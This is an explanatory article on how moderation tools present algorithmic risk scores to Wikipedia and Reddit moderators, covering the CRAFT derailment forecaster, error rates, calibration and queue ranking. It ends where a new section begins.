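# How moderation tools show algorithmic risk scores to human moderators

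## Moderators, work queues and risk scores: the background

Content moderation means keeping an online discussion within the rules of the site that hosts it. Moderators remove comments, warn or suspend the people who wrote them, calm disputes and, on some sites, approve comments before anyone else can read them. Many moderators now use software that gives each comment, edit or conversation a risk score, which is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to break the rules or lead to a breach. The moderator may see the number itself, or only a colour or a place in a list based on it.

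Paid staff do much of the moderation on the largest commercial platforms, such as Facebook. Wikipedia, Reddit and the chat service Discord depend mainly on volunteers, who usually belong to the communities they moderate. Wikipedia's editors elect administrators, who can delete articles and block users, but the site has no separate role for moderating discussions. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* that some administrators choose to watch over discussions and decide largely at their own discretion when to remove a personal attack.

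Neither volunteer nor staff moderators can read everything. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, of which the company removed less than 1% for breaking its policies. Reddit had 127 million daily users and more than 100,000 active communities at the end of March 2026. The problem also exists on a smaller scale. One Wikipedia administrator told Schluger and colleagues that some 60 to 65 ongoing conversations would always be at risk, far too many to follow. The administrator waited for someone to ask for help or noticed problems by chance while skipping between conversations.

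Moderation tools usually gather the items awaiting a moderator's review in a central list called a work queue, which Reddit calls the modqueue. A risk score can determine which items enter the queue and which the moderator sees first.

### Reactive, pre-screening and proactive moderation

Suppose a Wikipedia editor deletes a paragraph from an article. The paragraph's author asks why on the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes. The editor who deleted it replies that the source was worthless. The author remarks that some people obviously cannot read, and the editor calls the author an idiot.

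In reactive moderation, an administrator deletes an insulting comment or blocks the person who wrote it, but only after other people have seen it. In pre-screening, the comment waits in a private list until a moderator approves or rejects it. This protects readers, but moderators still have to read the insult, and the process takes a lot of labour and delays publication. The *New York Times* pre-screens its comments, and when Schluger and colleagues wrote, it could open comments on top stories for only eight hours on weekdays, even with algorithmic help.

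Proactive moderation means acting before a rule is broken. In the example, an administrator would step in after the remark about reading, or even after the curt reply, to prevent derailment, which is when a civil conversation turns into a personal attack or other uncivil behaviour. Wikipedia's rules allow formal sanctions only after an offence, so administrators use informal methods. Those whom Schluger and colleagues interviewed described joining the discussion to steer it back on topic, or leaving one neutral comment that addressed each side's concerns. Some post a general reminder to stay civil, which requires much less knowledge of the dispute.

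Proactive moderation is appealing partly because reactive moderation creates a dilemma. The encyclopedia may lose a valuable contributor if administrators block a rude but productive editor, but it may lose other people if they tolerate the rudeness. Speaking informally to the editor early on can avoid both losses. It can also backfire. One administrator had come to find such interventions ineffective because editors assume that an uninvolved administrator who joins a dispute is preparing to sanction them.

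Reactive and proactive moderation need different scores. A toxicity classifier, the kind of model behind most moderation tools, estimates how toxic a comment is. It should give the word "idiot" a high score and the opening question a very low one. Conversational forecasting predicts after each new comment whether the conversation will derail later. Its score can be high even when every comment so far is within the rules.

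Forecasts are harder to get right because the evidence is always incomplete, and they are also harder to check. A moderator can compare a toxicity score with the comment on the screen, but has to wait to check a forecast. If the moderator intervenes and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the intervention worked or the alarm was false. Schluger and colleagues warn that in the worst case, a false alarm could lead a moderator to shut down a civil conversation.

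### Thresholds and error rates

The tool turns both kinds of score into alerts by flagging every item that scores above a threshold. The table shows an invented example of 100 comments, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, which is 10% in this example. Recall is the share of harmful items that the tool flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (8 of 17, or 47%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool flags (9 of 90, or 10%).

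People often confuse the last figure with the share of alerts that are wrong, which here is 53%. Wikimedia's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis*, a planning ticket for a new edit filter, sets a target of "fewer than 15% false positives" but does not define the term. For the 100 comments in the table, a false positive rate below 15% would allow up to 13 wrong flags. If the target instead means that fewer than 15% of flags can be wrong, a tool that caught the same 8 harmful comments would be allowed only one wrong flag.

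The base rate matters as much as the quality of the model. If the same tool, with the same recall and false positive rate, screens 1,000 comments of which only 10 are harmful, it still catches 8 but also flags 99 harmless ones, so precision falls to about 7%. A tool that works tolerably on a page with many harmful comments can therefore give moderators mostly false alarms on a page with few.

Raising the threshold generally improves precision and lowers recall, so somebody has to choose a balance between the two. Wikimedia offered its volunteers several levels in ORES, a service that scores edits to articles. In settings from 2023, the loosest filter for damaging edits used the threshold with the highest recall at a precision of at least 15%, so up to 85 of every 100 edits it showed could be harmless. The next level required 45% precision. According to the on-screen labels, the loosest filter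 "flags most problem edits but includes many false positives", while the strictest finds a smaller share of the problem edits but raises few false alarms.

Calibration is a separate property. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the items scored 0.7 turn out to be harmful. If a calibrated tool halved all its scores, the order of the queue would stay the same, and so would the flags if the threshold were also halved. But a moderator who took 0.35 to mean a 35% chance of harm would be badly misled, because about 70% of those items would be harmful. Calibration therefore matters most where the interface shows moderators the number itself.

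All these measures depend on knowing which items are truly harmful. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years and found that moderators disagreed with each other on one case in seven. For those cases, a tool's precision depends partly on whose verdict the evaluator treats as correct.

### How scores reached moderators' screens

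Wikipedia's editors have used bots against vandalism since at least 2006. For edits that need human judgement, they turned to assisted editing programs such as Huggle, which queues edits by an algorithm's estimate of how likely each is to be vandalism. ORES made scores available to other tools, and Huggle's users could configure it to take those scores into account. According to Wikimedia, the ORES edit-quality models were meant to make it easier to filter Recent Changes, the running feed of edits, and to help identify people who had done damage in good faith. Wikimedia's *Status update June 3rd 2017* (2017) announced new filters for Recent Changes as a beta feature. Scores for comments spread in the same period. *Google just made its troll-detecting software available to developers* reported the February 2017 release of Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that detects abuse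 in online comments. The tools Jigsaw lists as built on Perspective include one that supports human review at the *New York Times*.

ORES is now mainly a name and a set of models. Wikimedia's engineers replaced its infrastructure with a newer system, Lift Wing, which now runs the old models. They scheduled the old web address to switch to a compatibility layer on September 25, 2023. The models still matter to patrollers, the volunteers who check recent edits. In February 2026, Wikimedia logged a fault in the ORES and Lift Wing infrastructure that stopped the filtering of Recent Changes.

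The intended successor to the ORES models is Revert Risk, a family of models that estimate how likely other editors are to undo an edit. Wikimedia's *Help migrate WikiLoop* recommends them as more precise, and the roll-out plan would bring a Revert Risk filter to more than 150 Wikipedias that lack ORES filters. However, one participant on a Wikimedia mailing list cited preliminary results in which Revert Risk did significantly worse than the ORES models for patrolling English Wikipedia. The Wikimedia team pointed to its published model documentation and the satisfaction of people who had switched, but neither settles how the two compare on English Wikipedia.

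Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with migration and explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced. By 2023, AI companies were also using Perspective to check the output of their own language models, as Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) described. General-purpose language models are now replacing Perspective for moderation at some sites. When users of the forum software Discourse asked what should replace their Perspective plugin, they were advised to use such a model with the software's automation features.

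Reddit is moving in a similar direction with Rules Hub, a set of AI-powered tools that it had tested in about 700 communities by August 2026. Moderators choose which of their rules the system should enforce. For each rule, they decide whether the system sends a match to the queue for a person to judge, filters it or removes it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*).

### The Cornell prototype

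Schluger and colleagues, all at Cornell University, wanted to know whether forecasts could help moderators who already try to act early. They interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators who moderate talk pages, each for about an hour over Zoom. They recruited by asking each participant to suggest others. The first half of the interview covered the administrators' existing habits. All nine believed they could foresee derailment in at least some settings, but only four felt confident they could do so anywhere on Wikipedia. In the second half, the administrators tried the researchers' tool on live discussions.

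The Cornell prototype is a website, password-protected to prevent misuse. For the study, it followed eight Wikipedia talk pages that the researchers chose because they expected conflict there: Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kim Jong-un, global warming, the disease COVID-19 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Because Wikipedia's software has no special support for conversations, the prototype compared successive versions of each page and used rules of thumb to identify new comments and the discussion each belonged to. At regular intervals, it passed the updated conversations to CRAFT, a 2019 forecasting model that estimates the probability that the next comment will be antisocial.

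Moderators see the results on two screens. The Ranking View lists the conversations from the highest risk score to the lowest. Darker red marks higher risk, and an arrow shows the latest change in the score. Clicking a row opens the Conversation View, which shows every comment with its author, its time and the risk score when that comment appeared.

Following the interview guide, the interviewer had the administrators judge a conversation before they saw any scores. The interviewer asked whether any comment was uncivil, how likely the conversation was to derail, and whether the administrator would monitor it or step in, then revealed the scores and repeated the questions. With the Ranking View, the administrators said which conversations seemed worth watching and what other information they wanted. The interviewer also asked whether they would monitor or intervene if the predictions had a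 precision of 20%, 50% or 80%, meaning that this share of the conversations predicted to derail really did. At 20%, four out of five interventions would be in conversations that were not going to derail.

This design can show what experienced moderators want from a display and whether they find the scores plausible, but not whether the scores improve their decisions. Asking moderators the same questions before and after seeing the scores is close to an experiment, but the paper reports opinions and quotations, not how many judgements changed. No comparison group judged the conversations twice without scores. The paper also does not report how often the conversations near the top of the list later derailed.

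The sample limits the findings further. Nine people found by referral may share an outlook, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have reached only one branch of Wikipedia's network of moderators. The researchers chose Wikipedia's administrators partly because they are used to algorithmic tools, which kept general doubts about automation out of the interviews. But that familiarity makes their reception of the prototype a poor guide to other sites. Reddit's moderators, for example, may be less inclined to intervene early. The pages were also picked for conflict, so their conversations probably derail more often than those on most of Wikipedia, which would make the alarms look more precise than they would be elsewhere.

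An hour is also too short for a moderator to learn how often the tool is wrong or to start relying on it out of habit. Schluger and colleagues call for observation over a longer period and on a broader selection of discussions, possibly in a sandbox, a test environment where mistakes would not disturb real editors.

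## What the number means: how a risk score is computed

In the Ranking View that Schluger and colleagues published, a dispute titled "Whitewashing alert" on the global warming talk page ranked third of 78 conversations, with a risk score of 0.54. A moderator could easily take this to mean a 54% chance of a personal attack. Whether that is right depends on what CRAFT calculates, which conversations its developers used to train it, and how often conversations derail on the pages the moderator watches.

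### From comments to a probability

CRAFT is the work of two of the prototype's four authors. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, wanted a model that could forecast derailment while a conversation was still going on, without knowing how long it would last. Many earlier systems used a fixed number of comments, often the opening ones, and so missed everything that came later. CRAFT instead works through the whole conversation in reply order:

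1. A neural network processes each comment word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers.
2. A second network takes these lists in order and updates a numerical summary of the conversation after each comment.
3. A third network converts the summary into one number between 0 and 1, which is the risk score.

Schluger and colleagues write the result as a formula:

CRAFT(c₁, …, cₙ) = p(cₙ₊₁ is antisocial)

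c₁ to cₙ are the comments so far, and cₙ₊₁ is the next comment, which nobody has written yet. When that comment arrives, CRAFT adds it to the summary and computes a new score for the one after it. In the earlier example of the deleted paragraph, the score after the author's opening question estimates how likely the editor's reply is to be antisocial. After the remark that some people obviously cannot read, the score estimates this likelihood for the next comment, which turns out to contain the word "idiot".

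The second network is there because tension can build up without any single comment being offensive, such as when one editor keeps asking for a source and the other keeps giving dismissive answers. To test whether CRAFT uses the order of the comments, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil took Wikipedia conversations in which it had predicted derailment and shuffled the comments that came before the one that triggered the prediction. In about a fifth of cases, CRAFT no longer predicted derailment at that point, so order does affect the score, but usually not enough to change the prediction.

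Training took two stages because labelled conversations are scarce. The model first learned to write plausible next replies from a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. The researchers then replaced the part that writes replies with the part that produces the score, and trained the model further with a set of 4,188 Wikipedia conversations, holding some back for testing. Crowdworkers had labelled each of these conversations by whether it led to a personal attack. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the model did no better than random guessing.

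### The next comment or the whole conversation

The formula concerns only the next comment, but much of the research treats the score as the chance that the conversation will derail at any point. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) define the target this way, and they ask language models whether the conversation will turn into a personal attack "now or at any point in the future". Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil mix the two readings. Their notation refers to the next comment, but they count an alarm as correct if an attack comes at any later point. On average, CRAFT's first correct warning came three comments before the attack.

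The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose a conversation will run for five more comments, and each has a 10% chance of being an attack if none has occurred before it. The chance that the next comment is an attack is 10%, but the chance of at least one attack among the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A moderator deciding whether to step in immediately needs the first figure, while one choosing which conversations to monitor needs the second. The prototype labels its column only "CRAFT Score", so moderators have to guess which probability it shows.

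Both readings also leave out the possibility that nobody replies. One administrator thought the final score of a tense conversation was too high because one participant would probably "rage quit" instead of posting an insult. CRAFT could not have learned to predict this, because another comment always followed the part of the conversation it was given in training. Its score is therefore better understood as the risk if somebody replies.

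### What training teaches the model to notice

Each label records whether a whole conversation ended in an attack, but not when it began to go wrong. Developers therefore usually train forecasting models on one snapshot of each conversation. The snapshot contains every comment before the attack or, if the conversation stayed civil, every comment except the last. The model learns to output 1 for conversations that ended in an attack and 0 for those that stayed civil.

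In use, however, the model must score the conversation after every comment. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) argue in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that training snapshots bias models toward detecting immediate tension at the expense of longer-term developments. For example, two editors might exchange sharp remarks before one apologises and they agree on a new wording. The training snapshot includes the apology and is labelled civil. The model never has to score the sharp remarks before the apology, so it is not trained to recognise tension that will pass.

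Tran and colleagues suspect that models overestimate the risk at such moments, and the thresholds they used are consistent with this. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of conversations. For their six best models, which did not include CRAFT, 28 of the 30 thresholds were above 0.5, and the average was 0.65. Without this tuning, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower. With these models, a score slightly above 0.5 would usually not have raised an alarm.

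The rule for flagging conversations may explain part of this. Researchers usually flag a conversation if any one of its scores exceeds the threshold, so long conversations have more chances to set off a false alarm. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) points out that one abnormal score at the second comment can flag a civil conversation even if all its later scores are low.

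A further experiment by Tran and colleagues supports the view that models mostly pick up present tension. They fine-tuned Gemma2 9B, an open language model from Google, for forecasting, then showed it only the latest comment in each conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%, and that of DeBERTaV3-large fell by just one point. Most of what these models use to forecast an attack is apparently in the latest comment.

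### How often the forecasts are right

*Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) shows how much harder it is to forecast an attack than to recognise one, by testing the same small language model on both tasks. The model classified 95.5% of the Wikipedia conversations correctly when it received the full text, including any attack, but only 65.4% when it received just the civil comments beforehand. Random guessing would give 50%, because half of the test conversations ended in an attack.

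Tran and colleagues made the broadest comparison of forecasting models, testing 13. Their main dataset contains 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Half ended with a comment that moderators removed for being rude or hostile. The researchers matched each one with a civil conversation of similar length under the same post, so a model could not succeed just by learning which topics cause trouble. They also tested the models on the labelled Wikipedia conversations. The table compares CRAFT with Gemma2 9B, which had the highest accuracy on both datasets.

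| Model | Test conversations | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | ChangeMyView | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma2 9B | ChangeMyView | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
| CRAFT | Wikipedia | 64.8% | 70.1% | 40.5% |
| Gemma2 9B | Wikipedia | 69.2% | 75.3% | 36.9% |

CRAFT flagged more than half of the civil ChangeMyView conversations. The Wikipedia figures are a better guide to the Cornell prototype, which uses the version of CRAFT trained on Wikipedia, but even on Wikipedia CRAFT flagged two in five civil conversations. Gemma2 9B did better, though on Wikipedia it was only 4.4 percentage points more accurate. The largest model in the benchmark has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the benchmark does not show the limit of what AI can do on this task.

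People find the task hard too. Kim and colleagues showed ChangeMyView conversations to nine volunteers. After each comment, the volunteers could raise an alarm or reveal the next comment. By the second round, they were about as accurate as Gemma2 9B on the same conversations, but they made different mistakes. They flagged 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model, and caught only 55.6% of those that derailed. These percentages are rough because the study had only nine volunteers and 84 conversations.

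Accuracy also depends on where a model was trained. Yuan and colleagues trained models on one site and tested them on another, averaging the results over training sets of different sizes. When they moved CRAFT from Wikipedia to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, its macro-F1, a measure of how well it identified both derailing and civil conversations, was 44.6, below the 50 expected from random guessing. But CRAFT reached 57.5 on a measure that uses only the order of the scores and has the same random baseline of 50. The scores still carried some information, but the threshold chosen on Wikipedia was wrong for ChangeMyView. The researchers' own model, which also learned during training to recognise what a comment does, such as complaining or criticising, did somewhat better, at 51.2 and 62.5.

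General-purpose language models can produce risk scores without any such training, but those scores can be too low or too high. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*, asked five open models whether conversations would end in a personal attack, and found a general bias against predicting one. The reported results imply that Mistral 7B caught only about 11 of 100 attacks on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite bias in GPT-4o. Given four examples to follow, it predicted derailment in 73.6% of conversations, when only half derailed. A site that switches language models could therefore see its scores rise or fall sharply even if its users' behavior hasn't changed.

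Results on the software site GitHub look much better. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise how participants in a thread treated each other, leaving out the technical content. They then used a second prompt to get a probability of derailment from the summary alone. With the Qwen 2.5 model and a threshold of 0.3, precision was 94.5% and recall 86.2% on 366 threads.

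These figures are not comparable with the benchmark. The researchers left out 34 threads where toxicity appeared without warning, so every toxic thread in the test contained an earlier sign of trouble, often open frustration or mockery. They also made each prediction for a toxic thread immediately before the first toxic comment, but a live tool could not time its predictions this way. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.90 to 0.80 on an older collection of GitHub threads.

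### Forecasting by generating possible continuations

CRAFT learned to write replies in its first stage of training, but the finished model does not use that ability. Zhang and colleagues tried forecasting by generating possible continuations of a conversation. They first fine-tuned the Mistral 7B language model on real discussions, because ordinary language models rarely produce offensive comments. The model then wrote five continuations for each test conversation. A separate classifier labeled each version of the conversation as derailed or not, and the majority label became the forecast.

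On the Wikipedia data, this method improved accuracy by 4 to 7 points over earlier methods and GPT-4o. It could also give moderators a more intuitive score, such as "four of five simulated continuations ended in an attack." But in the main Wikipedia test, the model always made its forecast just before the last comment, so the test did not cover the choice between raising an alarm early and waiting.

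Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea under live conditions, with a forecast after every comment. Averaging the risk over simulated replies slightly lowered accuracy on ChangeMyView, from 70.9% to 70.2%, and raised the false positive rate from 34.3% to 36.2%. The simulations were more useful for deciding when to hold back an alert. This cut the false positive rate to 26.7% at the same accuracy, although recall fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. So far, the only evidence that simulated replies improve the score itself comes from the easier setting.

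### Why rare derailments produce mostly false alarms

In the benchmark, half of the conversations derail. On a real site the share is much smaller, so precision is lower too. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of 1,000 live conversations will derail. A model with Gemma2 9B's recall of 76% and false positive rate of 34% would correctly flag 38 of the 50 derailing conversations but also flag 323 of the 950 civil ones. Only about 11% of its flags would be correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

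| Assumed share that derails | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the benchmark) | 380 | 170 | 69% |
| 10% | 76 | 306 | 20% |
| 5% | 38 | 323 | 11% |
| 1% | 8 | 337 | 2% |

Human forecasters would face the same problem. Under the 5% assumption, the volunteers' more cautious judgements in the experiment by Kim and colleagues would produce about 28 true and 148 false alarms, a precision of 16%.

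Measured base rates for derailment are hard to find. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call it "a relatively rare event" without giving a figure. The GitHub dataset that Yuan and colleagues used contains 696 civil threads and 202 derailed ones, but this ratio reflects its creators' decision to aim for four civil threads per toxic one.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the GitHub study by Imran and colleagues, as a by-product of their search for ordinary threads to compare with toxic ones. They collected the threads posted just before and just after each toxic thread in the same project, then checked 230 of them in random order. They judged 23 to be toxic and kept 17 of these, or 7.4% of the 230, as cases of derailment. The 5% assumption is therefore plausible for places where conflict has already broken out. But threads close to a heated dispute are probably more hostile than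 GitHub as a whole, and the figure is weak evidence about Wikipedia.

The calculation may be too pessimistic because the civil conversations in the benchmark come from the same contentious posts as the derailing ones. Many conversations on a real site are calmer, and a model would probably flag fewer than 34% of them.

A site could also raise the threshold, as Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil recommend for rare events. Imran and colleagues report CRAFT's precision and recall on GitHub at several thresholds, which are enough to calculate its false positive rates. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the false positive rate from about 29% to 8%. With a 5% base rate, precision would double from roughly 9% to 18%. But recall fell from 52% to 35%, so the tool would miss about two thirds of the conversations that derail.

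### What a score of 0.54 means

A score of 0.54 means that CRAFT rates the conversation as slightly more like the training conversations that were about to end in an attack than like those that stayed civil. It would mean that 54 of every 100 such conversations on Wikipedia will derail only if the scores were calibrated to the pages on which moderators use them. Schluger and colleagues cite CRAFT's F1 score of 69.8% as evidence that it is accurate enough to be useful, but they do not report checking its calibration.

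Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, describe a way to recalibrate a forecast without retraining the model. It has three steps, where p is the original score and p′ the corrected one:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

z′ = z/τ − β

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z′))

The first step converts the probability to log odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit, and the last step converts the result back to a probability. In between, τ (tau) makes the scores less extreme if it is above 1 and more extreme if it is below 1. A positive β (beta) lowers every score, and a negative β raises every score. A developer finds the values of τ and β that best fit a sample of conversations with known outcomes. Sicilia and colleagues generally used about 250 conversations, while Sicilia and Alikhani used 50.

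Suppose CRAFT's scores were perfectly calibrated for data in which half the conversations derail, and live conversations differed only in that 5% of them derail. There would then be 19 civil conversations for every derailing one, so the correction would leave τ at 1 and set β to log 19, or about 2.94. The displayed score of 0.54 would become 0.06, barely above the average risk of 0.05. The highest score in the published list, 0.776, would become 0.15. An attack would be more likely than not only if the original score exceeded 0.95.

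The conversations would stay in the same order, but a moderator might think that 54% justifies stepping into a discussion and that 6% justifies at most checking it again later.

The accuracy of the 6% figure depends on the assumptions behind it. If CRAFT overestimates passing tension, as Tran and colleagues suspect of newer models, the true risk could be lower. A site would need to estimate τ and β from its own conversations, which is difficult because few conversations derail. With a 5% base rate, a random sample of 250 would contain only about 12 or 13 that did. The site would also have to decide whether to count an attack only in the next comment or at any later point, since the two definitions would give different corrections.

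A calibrated score can also be uninformative. Sicilia and colleagues note that a model that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated. On a site where 5% of conversations derail, such a model would give every conversation a score of 0.05, which wouldn't help moderators choose between them.

Even a well-calibrated score is one model's estimate, and another model may give a different one. Sicilia and colleagues gave five language models the same Wikipedia dispute about whether a person was notable enough for an article. Two of the models were fine-tuned versions of a third, and all five had also received information about how often such conversations end in an attack. Their estimates of the chance of an attack in this dispute ranged from 20% to 70%, and it ended without conflict.

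## Ranked lists: ordering the queue by predicted risk

The Ranking View in the Cornell prototype gives each live conversation a row, shaded by risk. The columns show the conversation's rank, its risk score, an arrow for the change in score, and its name, which combines the talk page and the discussion title. The rows are reordered as new comments change the scores.

A ranked list is useful to Wikipedia administrators because the site's software makes discussions hard to follow. One administrator told Schluger and colleagues that there was no easy way to get updates about a single discussion, and sometimes left a browser tab open as a reminder. Another tended to move on from uninteresting topics and could miss when a dispute escalated.

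Five of the nine administrators said the score and the score change would help them find conversations at risk. One would monitor the conversations with the highest scores, "'cause it seems to be somewhat accurate". Another liked the arrows as a quick guide to which conversations to inspect.

A moderator doesn't need to trust a tool much to use its ranked list. One administrator would trust a browser plugin that pointed out a heated discussion, but was less inclined to trust one that recommended blocking somebody. Ranking a harmless conversation too high wastes a few minutes of the moderator's time, which is much less harmful than a mistaken block.

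### Huggle, the model for the list

Schluger and colleagues took the idea of a prioritised list from existing moderation tools, including Huggle's queue of possible vandalism. Huggle loads edits in real time and lets reviewers undo bad ones quickly. Anyone can download it, but unrestricted use on English Wikipedia requires rollback permission, which the site gives to trusted editors (*Huggle*, archived page). *Revision scoring as a service* (Halfaker, とある白い猫 and He7d3r, 2015) credits Huggle, a similar program called STiki and the bot ClueBot NG with reverting nearly all the vandalism on English Wikipedia.

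Huggle has its own rule-based score, and a setting controls how much the ORES score adds to it. In a discussion on Wikimedia's task tracker, one participant described ORES's role in Huggle as minor. Another disagreed, having found many cases of vandalism that only ORES had picked up.

The ORES score itself was hard to use. *Proposed Huggle improvements* explains that reviewers had to hold the pointer over an edit to see its score, which appeared as "a simple number on an unexplained scale". It suggested ready-made filters such as "Likely vandalism" and "Problem edits by good-faith newcomers". A single ranking by likelihood of damage mixes these two kinds of edit. A reviewer might revert both, but would probably warn the vandal and help the newcomer.

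The queue also suits edits better than conversations. A Huggle reviewer can usually judge an edit once and move on, but an administrator may need to return to a conversation several times. The Ranking View's four columns do not show whether another administrator has already looked at a conversation.

### Close scores and firm ranks

The table shows the top six conversations in the list that Schluger and colleagues published. The last column applies the correction from the previous section, under the same assumptions.

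| Rank | Risk score shown | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.776 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 0.619 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.540 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.534 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.512 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 0.507 | 5.1% |

The scores of the third and sixth conversations differ by only 0.033, and their corrected risks by less than one percentage point, though the ranking makes the third look clearly more urgent. Further down, the eighth and ninth conversations are 0.001 apart, and the fourteenth and fifteenth have the same displayed score. Differences this small are unlikely to mean much when, as in the earlier example, five language models' estimates of the risk in one dispute can range from 20% to 70%.

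A conversation's rank also depends on the other conversations' scores. It can climb from sixth to third without any new comments if three higher-ranked disputes calm down. Some conversation always ranks first, even when nobody is arguing. A moderator who always checks the top five will therefore read too much on quiet days and perhaps too little on bad ones. Grouping conversations with similar scores into a few broad bands would avoid some of this false precision.

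### Choosing what to rank by

The Ranking View orders comments only by how likely they are to break the rules, but a site may also care how many people will see a harmful comment. Suppose a moderator has five comments to review and time for two. The tool estimates the probability that each comment breaks the rules and the number of people who will read it in the next hour. Multiplying these estimates gives the expected number of readers a prompt review would protect.

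| Comment | Probability | Readers | Expected readers protected | Rank by likelihood | Rank by likelihood × reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.60 | 1,000 | 600 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.40 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0.10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |

If the tool ranks by likelihood, the moderator reviews A and B and, on average, finds 1.7 violations and protects 58 readers. If it ranks by likelihood times reach, the moderator reviews D and E and, on average, finds 0.5 violations and protects 3,000 readers. The moderator may well think the second list is broken, because there is a 54% chance that D and E are both harmless.

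Ranking by the product also requires better calibration than ranking by likelihood, because a model's scores can give the right order by likelihood but the wrong order once the tool multiplies them by something else. Suppose the probabilities in the table come from a model trained on balanced data, but only 5% of live comments break the rules. Correcting for this lowers A's probability from 0.90 to 0.32 and E's from 0.10 to 0.006. The order by likelihood stays the same, but the expected number of readers protected is now about 73 for C and 58 for E, so the moderator should review C instead of E.

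The calculation could include severity in the same way, as a weight that ranks a possible threat of violence above a more certain but milder insult. People have to choose the weights, because data can't determine how many insults are as bad as one threat.

On Wikipedia's talk pages, audience size is probably a poor basis for ranking. The administrators whom Schluger and colleagues interviewed cared mainly about the quality of articles and a good environment for editors, and an insult that few people read can still drive a valuable editor away. The researchers suggest that a later version of the tool could forecast outcomes other than antisocial comments, such as a participant leaving the site.

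A ranking can also favor newer or older items. Putting the newest first helps moderators act while a dispute is still going on. Putting the oldest first keeps people from waiting indefinitely for a decision on a low-risk item while new high-risk items keep moving ahead of it.

### How Reddit's moderators set their own order

Reddit's modqueue collects posts and comments that users have reported, that the site's spam filters have caught, or that AutoModerator has flagged or held back. AutoModerator is a bot that applies rules written by each community's moderators. The newer version of the queue lets moderators sort by criteria such as age and number of reports, while the old version offers few sorting options. In both, moderators can review items in any order they like.

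Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about how they use the queue. To recruit them, the researchers listed the communities moderated by people who had posted in five Reddit forums about moderation. They kept the 1,646 that were English-speaking, active and at least three months old, and that had at least 500 members and two human moderators. They stopped after contacting 1,400 of these because a controversy over other researchers' study on Reddit had made moderators distrustful. The respondents averaged 5.1 years of experience and together moderated 408 communities.

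In response to mostly open-ended questions about their working methods, 56 of the 106 respondents who used the queue described working through it in sequence at least part of the time, often from top to bottom. Several saw no need for priorities because they intended to review everything. One usually had fewer than 150 items and could clear them in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. For a moderator who reviews everything, a risk ranking would change only the order of review.

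Moderators who did set priorities often disagreed about them:

- Some took the newest items first because the activity was still going on. Others took the oldest first out of fairness, or to avoid leaving legitimate posts "in limbo".
- Some began with items held by filters, so that they could quickly release posts caught by mistake. Others began with user reports, which they thought more likely to reflect real problems.
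- Some checked posts before comments because more people see them. Others checked comments first because they expected more personal attacks there.

A few moderators worked through the queue in several steps. One recommended clearing the obvious cases, then working from oldest to newest but taking severe cases early. Another compared reports to smoke alarms, because a cluster of them probably means a bigger fire, and would deal with the whole thread before returning to the isolated reports. A list that scores each comment separately could scatter such a cluster across the queue.

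The software did not always let moderators sort the queue the way they wanted. One moderator wanted to see reports from people before those from AutoModerator but found no sorting option that worked, so they sorted by newest first. More than 84% of moderators said they at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, so even a well-ordered queue would not contain everything they need.

The survey is better evidence that moderators use various methods than of how common each method is. Respondents chose to take part and came from forums where moderators discuss their work. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan did not observe anyone using the queue, and they could not link particular methods to particular kinds of community. Still, moderators who disagree over whether a held post or a reported comment comes first are unlikely to agree on one formula for priority.

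### When the whole team starts at the top

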